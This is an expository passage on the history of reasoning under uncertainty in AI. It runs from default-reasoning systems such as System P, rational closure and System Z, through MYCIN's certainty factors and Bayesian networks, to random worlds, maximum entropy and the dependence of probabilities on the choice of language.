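
### Red birds

System P is safe but draws very few conclusions. From bird ⇝ flies alone, it doesn't follow that red birds fly, although nothing suggests that color matters. In 1996 Benferhat, Dubois and Prade, in *Coping with the Limitations of Rational Inference*, explained this irrelevance problem by ordering the eight possible combinations of being a bird, flying and being red. All three of these orderings satisfy bird ⇝ flies:

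| Most normal | Next | Least normal | Do red birds fly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| flying birds, red or not | all other combinations | | yes |
| flying birds that aren't red | red birds that don't fly | all other combinations | no |
| flying birds that aren't red | red birds, flying or not | all other combinations | no conclusion |

A rule follows in System P only if it holds in every preferential model that satisfies the listed rules, so System P gives no way to choose among the models' orderings. In terms of probability, it could be true that 99 percent of birds fly and no red birds do, as long as at most 1 percent of birds are red. Hempel's 1968 rule let scientists ignore Jones's bicycle ownership until they had statistics on bicycle owners, but System P has no such default.

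Kraus and colleagues had already proposed a further principle that would help, rational monotony:

If a ⇝ c, and it is not the case that a ⇝ not b, then (a and b) ⇝ c.

Rational monotony is the rule that only news we expected to be false should make us withdraw a conclusion. If we expect a great party and don't expect Peter to stay away, we should still expect a great party after hearing that Peter is coming. Unlike the rules of System P, rational monotony depends on what the reasoner does not conclude. Lehmann and Magidor proved that a consequence relation obeys it, along with System P, if and only if it comes from a ranked model, in which states are arranged in levels from more to less normal.

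Some philosophers reject rational monotony. In 1994 Robert Stalnaker discussed a reasoner who believes by default that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. She then learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots. She concludes that both were Italian or both were French, and still believes that Satie was French. She has no opinion on whether Verdi and Satie were compatriots, so by rational monotony, learning that they were should not change her mind about Satie. But she would then believe that all three were French or all three were Italian, and it seems reasonable for her to suspend judgment about Satie's nationality.

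Rational monotony also doesn't settle whether red birds fly. A reasoner who accepts it and believes that birds normally fly may either conclude that red birds fly or expect birds not to be red, but must do at least one. Lehmann and Magidor hoped to accept whatever held in every ranked model that satisfies the listed rules, but they proved that this gives exactly the same conclusions as System P.

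### Rational closure and System Z

Lehmann and Magidor therefore singled out one relation, the rational closure, which in effect treats every state as being as normal as the rules permit. Suppose the rules are bird ⇝ flies, bird ⇝ has wings, penguin ⇝ bird, and penguin ⇝ not flies. We can compute the rational closure in three steps:

1. Read every rule as if it had no exceptions. Penguins would then both fly and not fly, which is impossible, so penguins are exceptional. Other birds can satisfy all the rules.
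2. Keep only the rules about exceptional things, here the two penguin rules. Repeat both steps until nothing more drops out.
3. To decide whether a ⇝ c, find the longest list from these steps under which a is possible. Accept a ⇝ c if, under that list, a is impossible without c.

The full list allows red birds but not red birds that don't fly, so we conclude that red birds fly. Penguins are possible only under the list of two penguin rules, which exclude flying penguins, so we conclude that penguins don't fly. With *n* rules, the procedure needs at most on the order of *n*² checks, each an ordinary problem of propositional logic.

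Judea Pearl's System Z, published in 1990, reaches the same conclusions by giving each state a rank. The bird rules are at level 0 and the penguin rules at level 1, since penguins are exceptional. A state that violates no rule has rank 0. Any other state's rank is one more than the highest level among the rules it violates. A state of rank *k* has a probability of roughly ε^k, where ε is very small. We conclude c from a if the lowest-ranked state where a and c are true has a lower rank than the lowest-ranked state where a is true but c is not.

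Neither version lets us conclude that penguins have wings. Step 2 removes the bird rules, including the one about wings, even though that rule has nothing to do with flying. In both versions, a class that is exceptional in one respect inherits nothing from the wider class.

### Penguins without wings

Lehmann and Magidor knew about this problem and defended the result with another example. Suppose that most Swedes are tall and blond. Rational closure does not let us conclude that a short Swede is blond. If we later learn that most short Swedes are blond, we can add that as a rule. But if we had concluded by default that they are blond and then learned that only half of them are, no true rule would cancel the conclusion, since "short Swedes are normally not blond" would be false.

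The argument doesn't count against concluding that red birds fly. If birds normally fly but many red birds don't, red birds must be rare among birds. We can then add the true rule bird ⇝ not red, which makes red birds exceptional, so rational closure no longer yields any conclusion about whether they fly. The argument makes it reasonable to stay silent about short Swedes, but most people would still expect a penguin to have wings.

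Two later methods support the inference that penguins have wings. Lehmann's lexicographic closure, published in 1995, counts how many rules a state violates at each level and compares the highest level first. Maximum entropy, which Moisés Goldszmidt, Paul Morris and Pearl applied to default rules in 1990, selects the most spread-out probability distribution that satisfies the rules. In practice, this means assigning each rule a penalty and adding up the penalties for the rules a state violates. In this example, each bird rule has a penalty of 1 and each penguin rule a penalty of 2.

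| A penguin that is a bird and… | Violations of penguin rules | Violations of bird rules | System Z rank | Maximum-entropy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has wings and doesn't fly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| has no wings and doesn't fly | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| has wings and flies | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| has no wings and flies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In System Z, flightless penguins with and without wings both have rank 1, so we can't conclude whether penguins have wings. Under the other two methods, the winged penguins are more normal because they violate fewer rules.

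Both methods depend on how the rules are written. Suppose we replace the two bird rules with the single rule bird ⇝ (flies and has wings). In System P, the two versions have exactly the same consequences. But a flightless penguin violates the combined rule whether or not it has wings, so both methods no longer conclude that penguins have wings. Under maximum entropy, the separate rules make having wings conditionally independent of flying, given that something is a bird. The combined rule instead divides the probability of an exception equally among birds that fly but lack wings, birds that have wings but don't fly, and birds that neither fly nor have wings. Whoever writes the rules therefore makes assumptions about independence by how she words them, perhaps without noticing.

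Rational closure can also draw too many conclusions. Benferhat and colleagues start with the two Nixon rules, which don't imply anything about whether Republican Quakers are pacifists. They then add that all Quakers are Americans, that Americans normally like baseball, and that no Quakers do. Quakers are now exceptional Americans, so the rule that they are normally pacifists moves up a level and overrides the rule about Republicans. Rational closure now implies that Republican Quakers are pacifists, even though the added information is irrelevant to pacifism. This counts against Lehmann and Magidor's thesis that any reasonable system should accept at least the conclusions of rational closure.

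Experiments might show which conclusions people draw. In 2005 Niki Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter reported four experiments on And, Or and Left Logical Equivalence, in which people's probability judgments agreed fairly well with the limits that System P implies. Few researchers dispute these rules, however. Lehmann and Magidor didn't know whether people would expect a short Swede to be blond, and doubted that the answer should guide the design of AI systems, since people are notoriously bad at handling statistical information. They also thought that probably no single answer to the question in their title suits every situation.

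Benferhat and colleagues reported general agreement on System P as a cautious core, but not on rational closure. They proposed stating independence explicitly instead of relying on a general method to supply it. *An ordinal view of independence with application to plausible reasoning* (Dubois, Fariñas del Cerro and colleagues, 1994) had suggested a weak notion of independence for cases like the penguin's wings. Using this notion, a program can assume by default that properties absent from the rules, such as color, make no difference. For properties that the rules mention, someone has to specify what is independent of what. Benferhat and colleagues point out that declaring a rule independent of some further fact amounts to adding a more specific rule. For example, stating that being a penguin doesn't affect whether a bird has wings adds the rule that birds that are penguins normally have wings.

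## From certainty factors to Bayesian networks

Benferhat and colleagues wanted people to state which facts are independent of which. Probability theory has an exact way to write such statements, but in the 1970s and early 1980s most AI researchers thought probability theory needed too many numbers for a program to use. Giving a probability to every combination of *n* true-or-false facts takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, because there are 2ⁿ combinations and their probabilities add up to 1. For 20 symptoms and test results, that is 1,048,575 numbers. McCarthy and Hayes had rejected numerical probabilities in their 1969 paper on the frame problem because people don't ordinarily have the information to assign them. The computer scientist Simon Parsons recalls that in 1985 mainstream opinion still held that probabilistic methods required too much computation and data for realistic applications.

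Some medical programs did use probability, assuming that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that the symptoms are conditionally independent given the disease. With 10 diseases and 20 symptoms, such a program needs only 209 numbers, 9 for how common the diseases are and 200 for how often each disease produces each symptom. Researchers called this method "idiot Bayes". Both assumptions can be false, since patients can have two diseases at once, and fever and sweating tend to occur together whatever the disease.

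### MYCIN's certainty factors

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan looked for a way around these assumptions in the mid-1970s, while building MYCIN with colleagues at Stanford. The program diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended antibiotics, using rules that specialists had dictated, eventually about 500 of them. The specialists used phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", so most rules carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the evidence should lower or raise belief in the conclusion.

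A small example comes from David Heckerman's survey *The Certainty-Factor Model*. Mr. Holmes hears from his neighbor Dr. Watson, a practical joker, that his burglar alarm is sounding. Another neighbor, the more reliable Mrs. Gibbons, reports the same. Holmes has three rules:

- If Watson reports the alarm, it sounded (0.5).
- If Mrs. Gibbons reports the alarm, it sounded (0.9).
- If the alarm sounded, there was a burglary (0.99).

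Two positive factors *x* and *y* for the same conclusion combine to *x* + *y* − *xy*, which here is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. Watson's call raises the factor from 0 to 0.5, and Mrs. Gibbons's call raises it by nine-tenths of the remaining distance to 1. Factors multiply along a chain of rules, so the certainty factor for a burglary is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

MYCIN at first combined conflicting evidence by subtracting the total against a hypothesis from the total for it. Eight or nine favorable rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999, but one opposing rule of strength 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, and MYCIN disregarded hypotheses below 0.2. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the developers' book on MYCIN, describes the repair. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals, which gives about 0.99 in this case. The developers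 made the change because the old answers looked wrong, and other researchers later repaired default logics for similar reasons.

MYCIN also faced a better test than its developers' sense of what looked right. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult cases of meningitis. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had received, and the others came from five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one came from a program.

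| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 62.5% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 | 55.5% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable infection, while the student failed three times. Its lead of two ratings over the best specialist means little, since there were only ten cases and the judges disagreed a good deal. Still, the program performed at the level of the Stanford specialists.

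The certainty factors contributed little to MYCIN's performance. William Clancey and Greg Cooper, who worked on the project, reran the ten cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. MYCIN changed its treatment in one case when the scale was 0, one-third, two-thirds and 1, and in three cases when it was 0, one-half and 1. Rounding had little effect because the chains of reasoning were short, most conclusions rested on a single rule, and one drug often covers many organisms. The evaluation therefore gave good support to the rules but little to the arithmetic for combining certainty factors.

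### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that most of MYCIN's certainty-factor arithmetic was probability theory with independence assumed. He also showed that ranking hypotheses by certainty factor can put a less probable one first. A positive certainty factor is the increase in a hypothesis's probability divided by the largest increase possible. If evidence raises one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9, its factor is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If the same evidence raises another from 0.2 to 0.8, its factor is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, although the second hypothesis is still less probable.

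The definition didn't match the program either. Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, considered a hypothesis with probability 0.4, one piece of evidence with factor 0.7 and one with factor −0.5. By the definition, the probability ends at 0.41 if the favorable evidence comes first and at 0.76 if it comes second. Shortliffe and Buchanan had required that order make no difference, so Heckerman dropped their definition and asked which quantities could satisfy their requirements.

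He found that any such quantity must be a function of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. MYCIN's formula for combining two favorable rules corresponds to a certainty factor of 1 − 1/λ, where λ is this ratio. Watson's 0.5 then means that his call is twice as likely when the alarm has sounded as when it hasn't, and Mrs. Gibbons's 0.9 means that hers is ten times as likely. Multiplying the ratios gives 20, and 1 − 1/20 is 0.95, which is MYCIN's answer.

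Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given the hypothesis, and also given its negation. MYCIN applied the formula to any two rules with the same conclusion, which amounted to assuming this independence everywhere, though nobody had judged that it held. The assumption is stronger than that of idiot Bayes, which requires independence given each disease but not given the absence of each disease. With three or more possible diseases, the patients without a given disease are a mixture of patients with the others, and symptoms are almost never independent in a mixture.

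In an example from Heckerman's survey, radio, television and a newspaper all report that thousands died at Chernobyl. If each report supports the claim with a certainty factor of 0.5, the combined factor is 0.875. If all three reporters relied on the same telephone interview, their reports amount to a single piece of evidence, but the combination formula still gives 0.875.

### Cheeseman's defense

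In 1985, researchers who felt that the rest of the field wasn't giving probability a fair hearing held the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) declared that the many rival schemes were unnecessary and that "probability is all that is needed". Cheeseman thought even default logic was easier to understand in terms of probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley went further in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), challenging the field to produce anything another method could do that probability couldn't do better.

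Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy logic, answered that probability does not capture the meaning of vague statements such as "most of these patients are young". Glenn Shafer's objection concerned ignorance. His *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence* compared the Bayesian theory with his own theory of belief functions, which allows someone to leave part of her belief uncommitted. Suppose Holmes thinks Mrs. Gibbons is reliable with probability 0.8, and that if she isn't, her report of the alarm tells him nothing. Shafer's theory gives him a belief of 0.8 that the alarm sounded and 0 that it didn't, and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. A Bayesian has to divide the 0.2 between the two possibilities, and for that he needs a prior probability that the alarm sounded.

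Neither critic raised the most important practical objection, which was still the million numbers an expert would have to supply. In 1983 Cheeseman had proposed filling in the missing probabilities by maximum entropy, a method others later applied to default rules. This spares the expert from stating them but requires heavy computation. Another solution was to draw a graph showing which variables depend on which.

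### How a Bayesian network works

Judea Pearl set out this answer at length in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. A Bayesian network has a graph and a table for each variable. The graph has a node for each variable and arrows between nodes, and following the arrows never leads back to the same node. A variable's table gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, which are the variables with arrows into it. Heckerman gives a network for Holmes, who now also knows that earthquakes can set off his alarm and that the radio would probably report one.

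| Variable | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | none | 0.0003 |
| Alarm | burglary, earthquake | 0.01 with neither, 0.95 with a burglary only, 0.20 with an earthquake only, 0.96 with both |
| Newscast | earthquake | 0.0002 without an earthquake, 0.90 with one |
| Watson calls | alarm | 0.40 without an alarm, 0.80 with one |
| Mrs. Gibbons calls | alarm | 0.04 without an alarm, 0.40 with one |

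The neighbors' calls have likelihood ratios of 2 and 10, as before.

Any distribution over the six variables is a product of conditional probabilities, with each variable conditioned on all those before it. Using initials for the variables, with W and G for the two calls:

P(E, B, A, N, W, G) = P(E) P(B | E) P(A | E, B) P(N | E, B, A) P(W | E, B, A, N) P(G | E, B, A, N, W)

The factors need 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 numbers, or 63 in all. A missing arrow then lets us shorten a factor. Burglary has no arrow from earthquake, so P(B | E) is just P(B). Watson hears only the alarm, so his factor is P(W | A). What remains is

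P(E) P(B) P(A | E, B) P(N | E) P(W | A) P(G | A),

which needs the 12 numbers in the table. From these we can calculate the probability of any combination, and from the combinations any conditional probability. For example, a burglary that sets off the alarm, with both neighbors calling, no earthquake and no newscast, has probability 0.0001 × 0.9997 × 0.95 × 0.9998 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.00003.

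The saving grows with the number of variables. ALARM, a network that Ingo Beinlich and colleagues published in 1989 for monitoring patients under anesthesia, has 37 variables and 509 parameters. A full table for 37 variables would need more than 137 billion numbers even if each variable had only two values.

The missing arrows also imply independencies that nobody wrote down. Pearl and his students found a way to read them off the graph, called d-separation (the *d* stands for "directional"). We look at every path between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and ask whether what we know blocks it. There are three ways to pass through a variable in the middle of a path:

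- Chain (earthquake → alarm → Watson's call): knowing the middle variable blocks the path.
- Fork (Watson's call ← alarm → Mrs. Gibbons's call): knowing the middle variable blocks the path.
- Collider (burglary → alarm ← earthquake): the path is blocked as long as we know neither the middle variable nor anything that follows from it.

If what we know blocks every path, the two variables are conditionally independent, whatever numbers are in the tables. The two wet streets and Salmon's screening off are both cases of the fork. The street that may be wet from rain or from cleaning is a collider. The newscast and a burglary are independent until we learn that a neighbor called. The call is evidence about the alarm, so it opens the path and makes the newscast relevant to whether there was a burglary.

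### Explaining away

The numbers for Holmes, worked out from his tables, show how this goes:

| What Holmes knows | Alarm sounded | Earthquake | Burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.0% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Both neighbors called | 17% | 0.12% | 0.16% |
| Both called, and the radio reports an earthquake | 73% | 84% | 0.06% |
| Only the radio report | 12% | 57% | 0.01% |

The radio report makes it much more likely that the alarm sounded, yet it cuts the probability of a burglary by almost two-thirds, since the earthquake accounts for the alarm. Pearl called this explaining away. Without the calls, the same report would not change the probability of a burglary.

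Rules with certainty factors get this wrong. If we add rules from the newscast to an earthquake (0.9998) and from an earthquake to the alarm (0.95), the newscast raises the factor for the alarm from 0.95 to above 0.99. The rule from alarm to burglary then raises the factor for a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99, when it should fall. Adding a negative rule from earthquake to burglary would make Holmes doubt a burglary after a newscast even when nobody had called. To get every case right with rules, he would need one for each combination of observations.

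Heckerman traces the failure to an assumption that rule systems took over from logic, that a rule can be used no matter how its premise was learned or what else is known. Someone who knows that two lines are parallel can conclude that they don't meet. The assumption fails for uncertain rules, because whether an alarm points to a burglary depends on why we believe the alarm went off. The axioms in the Yale shooting problem had a related flaw, since they didn't distinguish a gun becoming unloaded for no reason from a death with a cause.

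The table also shows how easily a certainty factor can mislead a reader. Two calls with a combined factor of 0.95 raise the probability of the alarm to only 17 percent, because alarms are rare.

### Pathfinder

Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, provided the most direct test of declared independence against assumed independence. Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani built several versions of it. The program chose among more than 60 diseases using over 100 features visible under a microscope. In an early comparison within the project, idiot Bayes gave better diagnoses than either a method with MYCIN's stronger assumption or one based on Shafer's theory.

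Heckerman and Nathwani then compared idiot Bayes with a Bayesian network that included the dependencies among features. On 53 cases, the average expert rating of the diagnoses rose from about 8 out of 10 to about 9. They concluded that the network was at least as accurate as the expert who had supplied its knowledge, and that the gain justified the extra work. The modest difference suggests that idiot Bayes works fairly well in a field where the pathologist can assume a single disease. The study also weakened the old objection that probability requires too many numbers, since the network needed about 14,000 probabilities and assessing them took roughly 40 hours.

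Experts could do this partly because a network lets them choose the direction of each estimate. MYCIN's rules had to run from symptom to disease, but physicians find it easier to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom. That figure is also more stable, because it doesn't change when another disease with the same symptom becomes common.

### The cost of an exact answer

A network with few numbers can still take very long to compute with. Adding up every combination of six variables is easy, but for ALARM there are billions. Pearl found a fast method for networks in which at most one path connects any two variables, where each node only has to exchange messages with its neighbors. Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter extended it to all networks in 1988:

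1. Join any two parents of the same child with a line, and drop the directions of the arrows.
2. Add lines until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.
3. Collect the variables into groups that are all joined to each other, arrange the groups in a tree, and pass messages between them.

Holmes's network yields four groups. The largest contains burglary, earthquake and alarm, which have eight combinations, so the program never has to list all 64. But in a densely connected network, one group may contain most of the variables, and the method is no better than listing every combination.

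No known method avoids this in general. Cooper, who had helped to rerun MYCIN's cases in 1979, proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in every network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. His proof turns a logical formula made up of many small clauses into a network. Each variable in the formula becomes a coin toss, each clause becomes a node that is true when the clause is, and further nodes combine these step by step into a final node that is true only if all the clauses are. The final node has a probability above zero exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete, and computing the final node's probability would settle it.

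Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probabilities is hard too. Suppose a fast program could always estimate a conditional probability to within some error smaller than 1/2. We could use it to estimate the probability that the first coin came up heads, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is above 1/2, heads must be possible, and otherwise tails must be. We could fix that coin accordingly, do the same for the rest, and check whether the resulting assignment makes the formula true, which would solve the problem in logic quickly.

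Simulation works well when there are no observations, since we can run the network forward many times and count. Once we have observations, we have to discard the runs that don't match them, and in Holmes's network only about one run in 41,000 has both calls and the newscast. The hardness results are about the worst case, and exact methods handle ALARM without difficulty. But exact methods fail on larger medical networks, such as one with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings that Stanford researchers built in the early 1990s, where people had to settle for approximations without guarantees.

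### Where the graph comes from

Someone has to draw a network's arrows, or a program has to find them in data. In 1992 Cooper and Edward Herskovits generated 10,000 cases from the ALARM network and gave them to a learning program, along with an ordering of the variables that put causes before effects. The program recovered 45 of the 46 arrows and added one that wasn't in the original network. Without such an ordering, data may not determine which network is correct. A network with an arrow from earthquake to newscast and one with the arrow reversed can represent the same probabilities, so no number of cases can distinguish them.

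The table for a variable with ten true-or-false parents needs 1,024 numbers. Network builders usually avoid specifying them all by assuming that each cause's failure to produce the effect is independent of the other causes' failures. This assumption gives Holmes's 0.96 for a burglary together with an earthquake, since 1 − (0.05 × 0.80)/0.99 ≈ 0.96.

Bayesian networks therefore still assume independence, but each assumption is about a particular subject, so people can check it. Holmes's graph implies that on nights when the alarm sounds, both neighbors call 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 percent of the time. If his records show 40 percent, perhaps because the neighbors talk to each other first, he draws an arrow from Watson's call to Mrs. Gibbons's and replaces her two numbers with four. Every other table stays the same. MYCIN's formula did not allow such a correction, because it treated all pairs of rules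 alike. Shortliffe, who had designed MYCIN's model, came to favor networks himself. He and Heckerman concluded in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that networks overcome many of the model's limitations.

This requires the network to have a fixed list of variables. A missing arrow is the author's claim of independence, whereas ARC presumes independence wherever nobody has pointed out a connection. If Holmes hears that a thunderstorm passed over his house, he can't use the news in his network until he adds a node for storms, decides what it affects, and finds the probabilities.

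## Random worlds and the dependence of answers on the language

*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) proposed a method called random worlds, in which Holmes could add the news of the thunderstorm as one more sentence without estimating any probabilities. A user writes down everything she knows in an extension of first-order logic that can express frequencies as well as facts about individuals. The method considers all the possible worlds consistent with this knowledge base, and her degree of belief in a claim is the fraction of those worlds in which the claim is true.

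A world specifies which of N individuals each predicate applies to and which individual each name refers to. Every world gets the same weight, as in Carnap's m†. For a given N, the method computes the share of worlds consistent with the user's knowledge in which a statement is true. The user usually knows only that N is large, so her degree of belief in the statement is the value this share approaches as N grows.

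The random-worlds method treats frequencies as approximate. If exactly 80 percent of patients with jaundice had hepatitis, the number of patients with jaundice would have to be a multiple of five, which the statement isn't meant to imply. Each frequency therefore has a small tolerance, which shrinks to zero after N has gone to infinity. "Birds typically fly" means that the proportion of birds that fly is approximately 1. On this reading, default conclusions obey all the rules of System P, and they obey rational monotony except where the limit doesn't exist. Bacchus and colleagues derive these rules from the definition rather than postulating them.

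### From a frequency to one patient

Suppose the knowledge base states that about 80 percent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and that Eric has jaundice. The worlds that fit this knowledge base can be divided into groups whose members differ only in whom the name "Eric" refers to. Within each group, the name can refer to any patient with jaundice, and about 80 percent of them have hepatitis, so Eric has hepatitis in about 80 percent of the worlds. The degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is therefore 0.8. It is still 0.8 if we add that at most 5 percent of all people have hepatitis, or that Tom has it.

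The argument also determines which of two classes to use. If Tweety is a penguin, the name "Tweety" can refer to any penguin, and hardly any penguins fly. We conclude that Tweety doesn't fly, although he is also a bird, without writing an exception into the rule about birds.

Now suppose we learn that Eric is tall, and we have no statistics on tall patients. Half of the ways of deciding who is tall make him tall, whether or not he has hepatitis. Learning his height therefore rules out half of the worlds in which he has hepatitis and half of those in which he doesn't, and the answer stays at 0.8. But if the knowledge base states that nearly all patients with both jaundice and fever have hepatitis, and we learn that Eric has a fever, the answer becomes 1. The statistics for the narrower class determine the answer, as under Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity.

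Random worlds also handles two cases that earlier rules could not. Penguins inherit warm-bloodedness from birds even though they are exceptional in not flying, whereas rational closure would block the inference. Artificial classes like Wójcicki's also leave the answer unchanged. Eric belongs to the class consisting of himself and all the jaundiced patients without hepatitis, where the frequency of hepatitis is close to 0. Almost every large world contains such a class, so stating its frequency rules out hardly any worlds and the answer stays at 0.8.

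Hempel's 1968 rule gave no answer for a patient in two classes with different rates, if nobody knew the rate for people in both. Random worlds often gives one. If a share α of Quakers and a share β of Republicans are pacifists, and Nixon is the only person who is both, the degree of belief that he is a pacifist is

αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β)).

With α = β = 0.8 this is about 0.94, because the two pieces of evidence reinforce each other. If α is approximately 1 and β approximately 0, the two defaults conflict. The limit then doesn't exist, because the answer depends on which tolerance shrinks faster. Default logic has two extensions in the same case. If the user declares the two defaults equally strong, the limit is 1/2.

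The formula can also give misleading answers. Suppose that 9 percent of heavy smokers and 15 percent of people with high cholesterol get heart disease, and that hardly anyone belongs to both groups. For a man in both groups, the formula gives 1.7 percent, though most doctors would expect his risk to exceed 15 percent. The formula starts from 1/2 for any predicate about which the knowledge base has no information, so it treats a rate below 1/2 as evidence against heart disease. If the user adds that about 5 percent of the population gets heart disease, and that each group is a small part of the population, the answer rises to about 25 percent.

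### A sample teaches nothing

The same starting point prevents the user from learning a frequency from a sample. Suppose she examines 100 swans, finds them all white, and enters the 100 facts in her knowledge base. Each world in which the next swan is white has a counterpart that differs only in that swan's color, so her degree of belief that it is white is 1/2. If there are a million swans, about half of the 999,900 she hasn't examined are white in nearly every world, so she will be almost certain that about half of all swans are white, whatever colors she found in her sample. But if someone tells her that 99 percent of swans are white, her degree of belief that the next one is white will be 0.99. Bacchus and colleagues considered learning very important but concentrated on inferring beliefs about individuals from known statistics.

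### Maximum entropy

Random worlds yields definite answers because some frequencies occur in far more worlds than others. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 white swans out of 100, but only about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 80. In general, if the kinds of individual occur in proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, the number of ways to arrange N individuals grows roughly as 2 to the power N × H, where

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

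is the entropy of the proportions. Entropy is highest when all the proportions are equal. As N grows, nearly all the worlds that fit the knowledge base have proportions close to those with the highest entropy that the knowledge base allows. For one-place predicates such as "is white", the user can therefore find her degrees of belief by maximizing entropy instead of counting worlds, as Grove, Halpern and Koller showed in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* (1994). The connection seems to disappear for relations such as "is heavier than".

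Maximizing entropy makes quantities independent unless the knowledge base connects them. Suppose again that the street record gives only the totals, 25 rainy days and 8 cleaned days out of 100. If we count every way of choosing those days equally, each cleaned day is rainy in a quarter of the choices, so we expect 2 days to be both rainy and cleaned. The presumption of independence gives the same answer, which here follows from giving every world the same weight.

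### Colors, chords and emeralds

Weighing all worlds equally requires a list of worlds, and the list depends on the language. Halpern and Koller (2004), in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, ask how likely an object we know nothing about is to be colorful, meaning red, blue or green.

| What the language can express | Possible states | Colorful states | Probability of "colorful" |
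|---|---|---|---|
| colorful or not | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| exactly one of red, blue, green and colorless | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| red or not, blue or not, green or not | 8 | 7 | 7/8 |

The answer can depend on the language even when we know something about the world. Suppose half of all birds fly. In a language with the predicates "bird" and "flies", there are four kinds of thing, and maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/4, so the probability that something is a bird is 1/2. In a language with "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three kinds, because every flying bird is a bird. Each gets 1/3, so the probability that something is a bird is 2/3.

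Random worlds avoids one form of language dependence. Adding an unused predicate G to the language changes the predictions for F under Carnap's c*, but not under random worlds, because it multiplies the number of worlds of each kind by the same factor. The answers change only when the new language divides some possibilities more finely than others.

The principle of indifference had a poor reputation long before this. Joseph Bertrand gave the best-known example in 1889. Draw a chord at random in a circle of radius 1. How likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle with its corners on it? The chord is longer if its midpoint lies less than 1/2 from the center. Three ways of choosing "at random" give three answers:

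- Choose the two endpoints at random on the circle. If we place a corner of the triangle at the first endpoint, the corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer if it ends on the opposite arc. The probability is 1/3.
- Choose the chord's distance from the center at random between 0 and 1. It is less than 1/2 with probability 1/2.
- Choose the midpoint at random inside the circle. It must fall in an inner circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

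Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's chord problem has one answer, 1/2. If someone throws long straws from far away, he reasoned, the answer shouldn't depend on exactly where the circle lies, and only the rule that chooses the chord's distance from the center uniformly meets this condition. But this argument relies on knowing how the chords are produced, which Bertrand's question doesn't specify. Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, notes that ordinary probability theory has no rigorous version of the principle of indifference and formulates one within a richer system of inductive logic.

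Bacchus and colleagues attribute the bad reputation of the principle of indifference largely to paradoxes about infinite or continuous spaces, and they defend the principle for finite collections of worlds. This defense answers Bertrand's paradox but not the problem of the colored object, which has only two, four or eight states.

Goodman's "grue" shows that methods that do learn can also give answers that depend on the language. Something is grue if someone examines it before a fixed future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and so also grue. After ten emeralds, c* gives probability 11/12 that the next one is green if the language has the predicate "green", and 11/12 that it is grue if the language has "grue" instead. If the next emerald is first examined after the date, it is probably green according to the first calculation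 and probably blue according to the second.

Carnap replied that inductive logic should use only purely qualitative predicates, and that "grue" isn't one because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answered that this depends on which predicates we start with. "Bleen" is defined like "grue" but with the colors exchanged. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise", and would think "green" was the one that mentions a time. Goodman's own solution was to prefer entrenched predicates, the ones people have actually used in past predictions. W. V. Quine appealed to natural kinds and to a sense of similarity shaped by evolution. Either answer may explain why we say "green", but a program can't apply either one unless someone gives it a list of approved predicates.

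Random worlds gives both speakers the same answers. Replacing "green" and "blue" with "grue" and "bleen" relabels the worlds one for one, so their weights remain equal. But the answers agree only because neither speaker learns anything about unobserved emeralds from the observed ones.

### What independence from the language would cost

In 1961, Wesley Salmon defended a method of induction by appealing to the criterion that a method's answers shouldn't depend on the language in which the problem is stated. A commentator pointed out that Salmon's method also failed this criterion. Halpern and Koller proved that any method that meets it can conclude very little.

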